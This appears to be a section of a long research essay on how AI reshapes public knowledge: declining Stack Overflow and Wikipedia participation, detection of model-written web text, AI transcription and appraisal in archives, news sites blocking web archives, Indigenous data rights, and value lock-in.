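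AI is the obvious explanation for the later fall. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the company's own surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. But researchers can no longer measure AI's contribution with the same method. Good models are now available in Russia and China and are strong at mathematics, so AI affects the old comparison sites too.

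In October 2026, Stack Overflow responded to reports that it was dead. Its head of community argued, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. In the company's latest survey, 64% of developers said they visit the site less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers.

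The company has a point about the old answers, which are still online and which AI developers use for training. But when a programmer solves a new problem in a private chat, the next person with the same problem can't find the solution, or any later comment warning that it no longer works. The AI company may keep the conversation and learn from it. Some of this knowledge has therefore moved from public to private hands, while the rest was never recorded.

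Something similar seems to be happening on GitHub, where programmers share code and comment on one another's work. *Coding Alone?* followed individual developers and found that their output had become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews, comments and discussions. Their contact with new people and other projects declined more moderately. The study does not establish whether programmers now exchange the same knowledge through other channels.

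### Whether rare questions held up better

If AI mainly replaces forums for questions it can answer well, forums should lose common questions first. Stack Overflow fits this pattern. In the study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, posts fell most for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the same shift from 2020 to 2025. They used an AI program to sort 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose to 54%. Subjects that had been rare on the site also gained share. The researchers found no such shift between 2019 and 2022.

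They conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while "more complex, less common knowledge persists". The share of advanced questions did rise, from about 13% before ChatGPT to 54%, but rough estimates suggest that their number fell by more than 80%. Applying those shares to the whole site gives about 14,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200, out of 4,166 questions, in December 2025. The estimates are rough because the shares are for Python questions only.

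The same holds for rare subjects. By one of the study's measures, the least common fifth of topics made up about 8% of questions at the start. At that rate, the site would have received about 8,700 questions about them in November 2022, more than twice the number it received on all subjects in December 2025.

Some of the gains for rare subjects also came from new technology. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface became almost 19 times as common, and it counted as rare only because few people had used the interface before ChatGPT. The remaining questions on Stack Overflow are more varied in difficulty and subject, but programmers are recording far less about rare subjects than they used to. In model collapse, common items crowd out rare ones, whereas on Stack Overflow both are disappearing, and the common ones are disappearing faster.

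### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia covers far more than programming, but the evidence about it is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) tested whether people turned away from articles that ChatGPT could imitate. Their co-authors Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar also helped develop the economic model in which AI advice erodes public knowledge.

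The team took 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020 and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, write an article for each title. A program then scored how similar the two texts were in meaning. The team classed articles with above-average scores as ones ChatGPT could replace and used the rest as the comparison group. The study covered the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

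Articles up to six months old that were similar to ChatGPT's version received about 29,000 fewer views a month than the comparison group's trend would suggest. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but this difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. For articles more than ten months old, the effect on edits was close to zero.

Activity on the similar articles hardly changed, so the gap opened because the comparison articles gained readers and edits. ChatGPT may not have caused that increase. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the model would have imitated articles about later events badly. If 2023 brought more news that people wanted to read about, those articles would have gained readers even without ChatGPT. The sample also came from each month's 1,000 most-viewed pages, so it provides little evidence about the articles that hold rare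 knowledge.

Comparisons between languages are no clearer. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) looked for changes in Wikipedia editions whose readers had access to ChatGPT and in editions whose readers didn't. It reports a significant difference in the number of editors in Arabic and Italian, where ChatGPT was available, but also in Russian, Uzbek and Vietnamese, where it wasn't.

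Human page views on Wikipedia were 8% lower between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. In a statement quoted by FlowingData (2025), Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, attributed the fall to generative AI and social media, and especially to search engines that answer questions directly.

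Bots make these numbers uncertain. In May 2025, the foundation noticed a surge of apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil, that turned out to be automated. It improved its bot detection in response, and only then found the decline. According to a Wikimedia presentation, bots account for 35% of page views, and Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion bot views in 2025. If about 9 billion more bot views had been counted as human, they would have raised that year's human total by about 5%. A change in how many bots go undetected can therefore hide or exaggerate a decline of this size.

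*Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026) is a personal essay that Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, wrote with help from Claude. Henner reports that annual page views on Wikimedia's sites fell from 194 billion to 177 billion between 2016 and 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. New registrations fell from 317,000 to 202,000 a month. The pandemic brought a brief recovery in 2020, but by 2022 the numbers were falling again. Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire", and thinks younger people have moved from searching to scrolling.

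Over the same period, the number of edits rose by 37%. Wikipedia's volunteers are still recording plenty, but the work increasingly depends on existing editors. Many editors started as readers who noticed a mistake or a gap, so a loss of readers may take years to show in the articles. When fewer new editors join, Wikipedia also gains fewer people who know something the existing editors don't.

Wikipedia's volunteers have also acted to keep out unreviewed AI-generated text. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete AI-generated articles without the usual discussion if the articles show clear signs that nobody checked them, such as invented references. In June 2026, co-founder Jimmy Wales said Wikipedia doesn't trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026).

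### How much of the new web models write

As people write less on some sites, model-written text is increasing elsewhere. Two marketing companies published widely cited estimates in 2025. Ahrefs, in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, ran a detector on 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found some model-written text in 74% of them, though only 2.5% seemed to be entirely model-written. Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, examined 65,000 articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of it to a model. By that rule, about half of new articles were AI-generated by late 2024.

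The two figures are compatible because most pages mix human and model writing. Ahrefs counts a page whose author had a chatbot polish two paragraphs, but Graphite does not.

Both depend on detectors, most of which rely on model-written text being easy for other models to predict. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of the idea. One changes a few words in a passage and checks whether it becomes less probable, since a model's own wording tends to be close to its most probable choice. Another compares how well two related models predict the passage, to allow for subjects that are harder to predict.

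A detector makes two kinds of error. It flags a share f of human texts and misses a share m of model-written ones. If it flags a share q of all texts, the true share of model-written text is

p = (q − f) / (1 − f − m).

Graphite reported that its detector flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of the articles it had generated with GPT-4o for the test. If a detector with these error rates flags 50% of articles, the true share of model-written articles is about 48%. But the detector may miss more in practice, because people edit model-written text and newer models may be harder to recognise. If it misses 30% of model-written articles and still flags 50% of all articles, the true share is about 70%.

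False alarms matter more where model-written text is less common. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set their detectors to flag 1% of older articles. The detectors flagged just over 5% of new English articles, which suggests that models had written at least 4%. If the false-alarm rate on new articles had been 4% instead of 1%, the same result would suggest a minimum of only about 1%.

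Repetitive human writing can be mistaken for model output because it is easy to predict. Myakala and colleagues built a detector that judges whole collections of text by their range of words, their share of rare phrases and how closely three small language models agree about them. On legal, clinical and programming texts written by people, the detector raised four times as many false alarms as intended when it used a simple threshold. More careful calibration for each kind of text brought the rate close to the target. Such a detector might well flag a parish register that repeats the same formula for every baptism, and a developer using it to clean training data could then discard the register along with the spam.

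The share of model-written text also doesn't measure how much people write. If people keep publishing 100 articles a month and models add another 100, half of all new articles are model-written even though people write as much as before. These estimates show that training data from the open web need more filtering than before, and that human-written pages have more competition. They don't show a loss of human knowledge, and the detectors don't measure whether the new pages repeat existing ones.

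### Small-language editions of Wikipedia

The Greenlandic Wikipedia shows how model-written text could damage the record it came from. Greenlandic has about 57,000 speakers, and hardly any of them ever wrote for the site. Jacob Judah described the case in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). When Kenneth Wehr took over the edition, he found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost all of it, many of them by pasting in machine translations. One article listed Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles and later asked for the edition to close. Wikipedia's language committee agreed in 2025, partly because AI tools had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

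For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text on the web, so developers are likely to train models on it. A model that learns Greenlandic from bad translations will translate badly, and well-meaning contributors may then paste its sentences into other articles. Few readers can spot the mistakes, and those who do have little reason to visit an encyclopedia with so many errors.

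Machine translations are well documented in the Greenlandic Wikipedia and in other small editions. Volunteers who work on editions in four African languages told Judah that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Models probably learn from these articles and translate worse as a result, but this is harder to show. Developers seldom disclose their training data, and a model may translate a small language badly just because it has seen so little of it.

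The damage also differs from the decline of Stack Overflow, because the amount of text in these editions grew but much of it was wrong. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a simple model that false synthetic data set a limit on accuracy that more data can't remove. A language with few genuine texts has little to offset the false ones. Closing the Greenlandic edition removed a bad source without destroying anything Greenlanders had written elsewhere.

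Small Wikipedia editions had automatically generated articles before chatbots existed. In the 2010s, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson used databases to create millions of articles, mainly about species and places. These made the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, one of the largest. Most of these articles are short and follow a template.

Wikimedia's Content Translation tool can also help. It drafts a translation of an existing article for an editor to correct, and limits how much of the machine's text the editor can leave unchanged. Wikimedia reports that volunteers delete articles made with this tool less often than those written from scratch. This may be partly because a translated article already has a subject and sources that another edition accepted.

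Such tools could fill large gaps. By Henner's figures, the Hindi edition has 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, and the Swahili edition has 80,000 for 100 million. Checking by fluent speakers seems to matter most. Judah contrasts Greenlandic with Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland with a few hundred speakers. Volunteers built an Inari Saami edition of several thousand articles, and a fluent speaker corrected each one.

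Even a perfect translation doesn't record anything new. It gives Swahili speakers an article that English speakers already had, but a remedy known only in one Tanzanian village has no English article to translate. A Wikipedia edition could grow quickly through translation and become more like the English one.

### Whether researchers converge on fewer topics

Research is meant to produce new knowledge, so studying a narrower range of topics would matter even if researchers published just as much. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but as a group they covered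 a smaller range of topics.

Papers that used AI covered a range of content about 4.6% smaller than papers that did not. This range is how widely a sample of papers spreads when each paper's content is represented as a list of numbers. Scientists who built on the same AI paper also engaged with one another's work 22% less.

The papers go back to 1980, and for most of that time AI in research meant programs that find patterns in data, so this narrowing isn't an effect of chatbots. Pattern-finding programs need large datasets, so scientists use them where data are plentiful. That could narrow research if scientists leave subjects with little data for subjects with a lot. But the same result would appear if nobody changed subject and people in data-rich fields were the first to adopt AI.

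The measure also compares samples of equal size. If AI lets scientists publish three times as many papers, their combined work could cover more topics than before, even if each hundred papers cover slightly fewer. The study is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted research is more concentrated than other research, but it doesn't show that fewer topics receive attention overall.

Language models may have a different effect from the older tools. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied papers from three large preprint repositories, where researchers post work before journals publish it. Researchers who appeared to use language models for writing produced more papers and drew on more varied earlier work. One would expect less variety if chatbots kept directing everyone to the same famous papers.

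The researchers inferred language model use from the wording of the text, so they could miss people who used a model to find literature but wrote the text themselves. A longer and more varied list of references also doesn't prove that anyone read the works in it.

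## Reports from archives, libraries and communities that hold rare knowledge

Much rare knowledge has never been online and exists only on paper, on old tapes or in people's memories, so web crawlers can't collect it. Arabic manuscripts alone fill an estimated three million or more volumes, according to *ATHAAR* (El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues, 2026), and software still reads them badly. AI could bring a good deal of this material back into use, but some could be destroyed if archives rely on AI to decide what to throw away.

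### From storeroom to reader

Archivists first appraise records and keep those that The National Archives (2016) in Britain calls "of continuing value". They then describe these in a catalogue, protect them from damp, fire and outdated file formats, and open them to readers after checking for confidential information.

*Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study of government archives from Loughborough University and the University of Oxford, recommends using AI mainly to appraise records, find confidential material and write catalogue descriptions. Archivists interviewed for the study said that they now receive more emails and other digital files than any staff could read. John Sheridan of The National Archives expects archives to work like a series of sieves, in which simple programs sort the files and language models then pick out material for experts. Many readers now want a summary of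 the records instead of the records themselves, and archives are experimenting with retrieval-augmented generation to provide one.

### Deciding what to keep

New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, has 32,000 entries for its own office records, which go back to 1865. Staff have to match each one to a class in official schedules, which determine whether the museum keeps the record, destroys it or sends it to the national archive. As Watkins and Twist (2026) report in *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?*, an ordinary word-matching program failed, partly because "donation" could mean either money or an object for the collection. An OpenAI model then returned classes that didn't exist. After the museum simplified the schedules and added automatic checks, the model returned a plausible class about 75% of the time. A batch of 1,000 records took 3.5 hours and cost about NZ$12.

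"Plausible" was a lenient standard, meaning only that a human appraiser could reasonably have chosen the same class from the description. Many of the model's failures were also defensible. But the choice between two similar classes can determine whether a research file stays in the museum or goes to the national archive. Te Papa is also investigating how it acquired objects in colonial times, so a dull memo may matter more than its catalogue entry suggests. Checking the model's choices took a long time, and the museum decided not to adopt the system. Watkins and Twist think it may be better to improve the descriptions first.

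A good average can hide poor results on unusual records. NSW State Archives in Australia tested a program that sorts government files into classes. The archive measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's choices that are right with the share of the right files it finds. A perfect score is 1. The program scored 0.97 on a sample of 25,000 files. When the archive left out one class, which seems to have contained more than half of all the files, the score on the rest fell to 0.62. It rose to 0.70 when the archive also left out every class with fewer than 200 files, which suggests that the program did worst on the rarest kinds of record.

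A mistake in appraisal is much more serious than the same mistake in a catalogue. Suppose a program labels the priest's household book as routine accounts. In a catalogue, the label hides the salve recipe, but the book stays on the shelf and anyone who opens it can correct the entry. If the archive uses the label to decide what to keep, it may shred the only copy, and nobody can then find the mistake by checking the collection. One model may also overlook the same kind of record in every box, whereas ten archivists will probably overlook different things.

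Without machine appraisal, however, many records may not be appraised at all. Archives New Zealand's *Archives in the cloud proof of concept report*, on a 2022 trial of automatic sorting, warns that without new methods there will inevitably be "gaps in the memory of government". Files that nobody has time to appraise can sit on a server until somebody deletes them all. A program that saves half of the valuable ones would then be an improvement, unless the archive would otherwise have kept everything.

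Using AI to describe records carries less risk. *Vidya* (2026) presents a system in which language models draft catalogue entries that follow international archival standards, to help archives work through their backlogs. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in the United States publishes AI-processed records before anyone has reviewed them. According to *The Living Library* (2026), each record shows its review status and what AI generated, and experts correct the entries later. The library uses GPT-4.1 to read the scans and can process them again with a better model. This approach seems worthwhile for records that would otherwise wait years for a description, because even a faulty entry can lead a reader to the scan.

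### Reading old handwriting

Searching a transcribed scan works only if the transcription is accurate enough. Researchers measure accuracy by the character error rate, which is the number of letters that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the text, divided by the length of the correct text. If 2% of letters are wrong and the errors fall at random, a five-letter word such as "larch" is transcribed correctly about 90% of the time. If 20% are wrong, it is transcribed correctly only about a third of the time. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) also warns that even modest error rates can make words impossible to find.

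AI now transcribes clear English handwriting about as accurately as a professional typist. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* describes a test on 50 documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, including letters and minutes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 1.67% of characters wrong, or 0.69% if punctuation and capital letters don't count. Transkribus, the best-known specialised program, gets about 8% wrong without extra training. Gemini's transcriptions cost around one US cent per page, so a local history society could afford to transcribe thousands of pages.

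*Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow* describes medieval registers that a Spanish archive had scanned and put online but that nobody had transcribed in bulk. In February 2026, Gemini read them better than a Transkribus model that the researcher had trained on 60 hand-transcribed documents. By March, Anthropic's Claude Code was downloading whole registers, having Gemini and Claude each transcribe every page, and merging the results. This process can make neglected records searchable within weeks.

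Less common scripts are much harder for AI models to transcribe. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports December 2025 tests of several general-purpose models on medieval court records. Gemini 3 Pro produced a usable transcription, with fewer than 30% of words wrong, for three test cases. It returned nothing for two and the wrong number of lines for nine. Its predecessor had produced nothing usable, so newer models may do considerably better.

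El Jamiy and colleagues tested models on Arabic works of astronomy and mathematics, including 13 handwritten copies of one chapter by the 11th-century scholar al-Bīrūnī. They concluded that current systems still have difficulty with such texts. The copies vary in script, some have faded or torn pages, and few transcriptions of such texts exist for training models. Models therefore tend to be most accurate on kinds of writing that are common in their training data, much as they are more accurate on popular facts than on obscure ones.

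The accuracy a transcription needs depends on its purpose. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) compared four tasks scholars do with Greek papyri. One still worked when 20% of characters were wrong, while another needed an error rate of 3% or lower. A rough transcription may be enough to show a historian which of 500 household books to open, but it should not be used as a recipe for making a salve.

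### Mistakes that look right

Programs that recognise only the shapes of letters often make obvious mistakes. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026), one such program turned "Celtæ" into "Celteze". A model that has also learned language tends to replace a doubtful word with a plausible one, which a reader is less likely to question. In an extreme case from *CHURRO* (2025), a model that couldn't read an 18th-century Dutch letter wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

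Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, studied these errors in records that human rights investigators use from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Because the archive is sensitive, they chose 17 programs that can run on a local computer and tested them on 175 pages. Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median error rate, 1.7%, but its average was 11% because it failed badly on a few pages.

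The researchers had told the models to keep the original spelling, but Qwen still corrected *avejas*, a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees. Another model, Surya, kept more of the original spelling but often chose English words where the Spanish was hard to read. Names and dates are especially vulnerable because the rest of a sentence seldom shows what they should be. One wrong letter in a surname hardly changes the error rate, but it may prevent a family searching for a missing relative from finding the page.

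This resembles the drift towards probable text in the experiments with successive models. In the English test, 61% of Gemini's errors replaced the text on the page with something more common. If the priest used a dialect word for larch resin, a model might write the standard word instead. More people would then find the recipe, but anyone who read only the transcription would miss what could be the only record of the dialect word.

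Comparing several models can catch many of these errors. Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes a method that flags every word where Gemini 3 Pro's transcription differs from that of either of two other models. In about 10,000 words, a person checked 374 differences, around 4% of the text, and found 106 of the 139 errors that weren't just punctuation or capitals. All three models made the same mistake in the other 33. About a third of those were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" for the writer's "Mooss", so agreement between models is a weaker sign of accuracy for unusual words than for others.

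It also helps to mark doubtful passages in a transcription. The papers of the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky fill 51,008 scans. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026) describes a machine transcription of all of them, which contains 299,939 marks of uncertainty, about six per scan. Nobody has checked the whole text by hand. In a typed letter from 1905, 98.1% of characters matched the published version. The project publishes a file only after transcribing all of it, because a reader might not notice if the middle were missing.

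A failed transcription can also keep a document out of an AI system. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a digital assistant built on civil rights archives, including the papers of the newspaper editor John Henry McCray. In 2018, a program transcribed 19,504 of his documents, often badly because many were handwritten. The transcript of one printed page contained only two words. The developers sensibly excluded unusable transcripts from training, but the assistant can't learn from those pages until someone transcribes them again.

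### Charred scrolls and broken inscriptions

AI has also recovered texts that no living person had read. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it charred a library of papyrus scrolls in the Roman town of Herculaneum. Hundreds remain sealed because opening them would destroy them. In June 2026, Vesuvius Challenge announced in *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) that researchers had read the surviving text of one, PHerc. 1667, without opening it. They scanned the scroll with X-rays, traced the wound sheet through the three-dimensional image and flattened it digitally. Machine learning then brought out faint traces of ink, and papyrologists read the letters.

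The scroll contains the lower parts of about 22 columns of Greek, apparently from a Stoic work on ethics. Earlier attempts to open it by hand, the last in the 1980s, destroyed the outer layers and left a core about 8 cm high, of the original 19–24 cm. The find still matters because the early Stoics' own books are almost entirely lost, and modern readers know them mostly through later writers, some of them hostile, as with Basilides.

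A program that finds ink can produce false patterns, so its results need independent checks. The researchers X-rayed another scroll at higher resolution, which made its ink directly visible. The letters matched those that a 2023 team had recovered with machine learning from lower-resolution scans.

People can also favor the readings they expect. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) describes a passage that several teams had partly recovered. Papyrologists couldn't agree on what followed the first letters until a clearer image showed a decisive stroke. The text then appeared to be "that which is in itself desirable", and parallels in Aristotle and other philosophers made this reading more convincing. A phrase that no other surviving author used would have been harder to confirm.

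Google DeepMind's Aeneas, released in 2025, suggests missing words in Latin inscriptions after training on more than 170,000 others. Its suggestions are hypotheses about the lost text, unlike a scan of surviving ink, which recovers the text itself. For gaps of up to ten characters, the right text was among its top 20 suggestions 73% of the time. Aeneas also shows similar inscriptions so historians can judge its suggestions. It should work best on standard formulas, such as those on gravestones, and worst on a phrase that someone carved only once.

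### News sites that block web archives

AI helps people read old paper documents, but fear of it is making recent web pages harder to preserve. News sites can ask particular crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 241 news sites that named at least one crawler linked to the Archive in January 2026, and 382 in May. Most were local, and 93% were in the United States. heise online found *El País* and *Le Monde* among the European titles but no German ones.

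The figures are only a rough guide to what the Archive can no longer copy, because part of the increase came from a wider search and some sites block crawlers that the Wayback Machine doesn't use. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites a separate count of 23 major news sites that block "ia_archiverbot", but Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use a crawler of that name.

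Publishers worry that AI companies could take their articles from the Internet Archive without paying. Robert Hahn of *The Guardian* called the Archive's API, which lets programs fetch stored material, an "obvious place" for AI companies to look, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. The Archive says it limits bulk downloads and watches for scraping.

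In a statement last updated in June 2026, the Internet Archive calls the publishers' concerns "unfounded" and cites Deck. But Deck made a weaker claim, that publishers had no direct evidence of such scraping. A 2023 *Washington Post* analysis found the Archive's web address among the sources of C4, the training collection also used in the study of African American Language. The risk is therefore real, but nobody has shown that it is large, and AI companies can often copy the same articles from the publishers' sites.

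How a publisher restricts access affects the historical record. *The Guardian* lets the Archive copy its pages but keeps them out of public view, so a later editor could release them. A page that no crawler copies may be lost when the site closes. Local papers are often the only ones to report a flood or a council vote in a small town. B.J. Mendelson, who covers an area of New York state with few surviving news outlets, told the Archive's supporters that his work relies on stored articles from papers that have closed. EFF, a digital rights group, says the Archive is often the only place where readers can see how a publisher has changed an article.

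Publishers' own archives aren't always complete. Graham recalls a senior researcher at *The New York Times* telling him that the Wayback Machine had material the paper couldn't find in its own files. The Internet Archive's statement that it saved roughly 15% of vanished web pages, which TechCentral.ie repeats, understates its success. In Alam's study, about 15% seems to be the share of all pages that had vanished but were saved in the Wayback Machine, which is more than half of the vanished pages.

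National web archives provide some protection, but their powers differ. Since 2013, British law has let the legal deposit libraries copy UK websites without asking permission, although readers usually have to visit a library to see the copies. Ireland's National Library has no right to collect every Irish site, and its web archive runs on the same infrastructure as the Wayback Machine. The media commentator Fehrensen wants publishers and archives to agree on a technical way to separate preservation from AI training (quoted in DW, 2026). He also wants web archives to have a special legal status, so that the record no longer depends on one American nonprofit.

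Publishers might have less reason to block archives if AI companies paid them for news, unless they came to see every free copy as a threat to those payments. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that more than 40 new members had joined a group of publishers that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news.

In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (2025), GLAM-E Lab investigated reports that crawlers were overwhelming the systems that keep libraries' and museums' digitised collections online. Requiring a login in response also makes it harder for ordinary readers and search engines to find the priest's book.

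### Speech tools for small languages

Many languages have few written records but a good number of recordings, such as interviews with elders and old radio programmes. A speech recogniser can turn these into searchable text, a job that takes a person several hours for every hour of tape. In November 2025, Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a free family of speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such system had covered before. Its largest model got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages. Only 36% of the languages with less than ten hours of training audio met that standard.

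Speech tools work worst for the least recorded languages, but the gap can close quickly if speakers make more recordings. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read Māori phrases aloud on a website, and some 2,500 of them recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recogniser, and later versions reached about 92% accuracy. It uses the tool to transcribe decades of broadcasts with native speakers, many of whom have died.

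Te Hiku Media kept control of the recordings of Māori speech. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, and says that any project using the data must benefit Māori people. Te Hiku Media turned down outside companies that wanted to buy the recordings, because its leaders feared that others would sell the language back to the people who had provided it. The project is unusually good evidence that a small community can build a useful AI tool without giving up its data. However, Māori has official status and a network of broadcasters, and this would be much harder for a community whose language has 40 elderly speakers.

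### Knowledge with its own rules

Some knowledge is rare because a community chooses to restrict it. The community may allow only certain families to sing a song, or teach a ceremony only to people who have reached a certain age. Judging the ceremony by the number of records that mention it would make it look endangered, even if the restriction were working as intended. Publishing the ceremony would make it less rare but could damage the tradition.

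The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to deal with such cases. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it. Researchers and companies must show how their work supports the people concerned and put those people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage. CARE complements the earlier FAIR principles, which cover how to make data easy to find and reuse but not who should have a say in it.

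Applying such principles can make an AI system less capable. Before its appraisal trial, Te Papa consulted Amber Aranui, its curator of Māori knowledge, and then withheld provenance notes and the names of associated people and places from the model. These protections were reasonable, but the model later failed mainly because it missed the wider context of the records, and the withheld notes may have contained some of that context.

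Communities face a similar dilemma with commercial models. If a community's own account of a tradition stays out of the training data, a chatbot may still answer questions about the tradition using the accounts of missionaries, colonial officials or tourists. The community's account becomes less visible, and outsiders may take the chatbot's answer as the best available.

If the community contributes its knowledge, a model may describe it more accurately. But the model may also give a restricted story to anyone who asks, at any time of year, with no indication of who is allowed to tell it. The community usually can't undo this, because developers have no reliable way to remove a fact from a trained model, let alone from copies that other people have downloaded. A company can also profit from the knowledge without paying the people who kept it alive.

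A community has good reason to wait before giving material to a developer, because it can add material later but can seldom take it back. Recording is different because waiting can mean losing the knowledge when the last practitioners are old, and the community can keep control of recordings by storing them in a locked archive. It can decide later whether to train its own model on the recordings, as Te Hiku Media did, or to let an AI system search some of them for approved users. Search is easier to undo than training because the community can withdraw an item from the collection, although copies of earlier answers may remain.

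Outsiders still need a way to learn that the tradition exists. A catalogue entry can name a ceremony and the people to contact about it without describing the ceremony. A chatbot with access to that entry could refer readers to the community instead of guessing at what the ceremony involves.

### Which safeguards protect what

Keeping the original files protects against bad transcription and description. If a model modernises the priest's spelling, a better model or a patient reader can return to the scan. The paper originals are worth keeping too, because a scan can cut off a margin and, as the Herculaneum scrolls show, later technology may recover things that today's can't. But keeping every original doesn't ensure that anyone will find a salve recipe among them.

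Provenance records show where a text came from and what has happened to it since. For a machine transcription, they should identify the model and version, link to the scan and show whether a person has checked the result. Historians can then distinguish the original writer's words from a model's guesses, and developers can leave doubtful text out of training. The records help only if they stay attached to the text, and a crawler that copies a page into a training collection may drop them.

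Open models can make the process easier to repeat. A commenter on Generative History's second test pointed out that Google had already shut down the Gemini 3 preview version it used. An archive can store its own copy of an open model such as CHURRO and rerun it years later, though a commercial model may be more accurate.

Collections of human text with known dates protect the supply of training data. Web copies from before ChatGPT's release contain very little chatbot writing, so they provide the kind of stable source that prevents collapse in the mathematical models. But they preserve old gaps as well as old knowledge, and they lack anything people have learned since. Archives therefore need to keep adding new human writing with evidence of who wrote it and when, which is harder when websites block web archives.

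Several copies protect against fire, bankruptcy and deletion, but only if the same event can't destroy them all. If each of three copies has a 10% chance of being lost over a century, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance of an event that destroys all of them at once, such as a court order against the one organisation that holds them, the total risk rises to about 2.1%. A fourth copy would hardly lower that risk unless a different owner held it in another country.

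Human review before disposal protects records that no other safeguard could bring back once destroyed. Checking a random sample is a good start, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. If an archivist reads 300 randomly chosen records that a program has marked for destruction and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean up to 200 wrongly destroyed records out of 20,000. The archivist should also check records that fit no class well and those from people or places that the rest of the collection barely covers, which would probably include the priest's household book.

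## Whether narrower knowledge could lock in values and worldviews

Medicine loses little if the priest's salve disappears for good. The worry about lock-in is that a society could lose something more important, the ideas it would need to notice that its beliefs are false or its values cruel.

### What counts as lock-in

EA Forum's *Value lock-in* gives the simplest definition of the term, as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future. The philosopher William MacAskill popularised the idea in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the claims behind this comparison contentious, including the claim that history is malleable early on and becomes rigid later.

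MacAskill later argued in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that such definitions are too narrow because they exclude cases where a ruler could change society but never wants to. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under it, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. Values are locked in worldwide if all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that set.

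By this definition, a view can dominate for centuries without being locked in. Most educated Europeans believed for well over a thousand years that the sun circles the earth, but astronomers eventually overturned the belief.

*What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, distinguishes deliberate lock-in from accidental lock-in. Losing rare knowledge would probably lead to the accidental kind. The survey also describes what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a desired dystopia, where people want the world they have because they don't realise how far it falls short of what they could have had.

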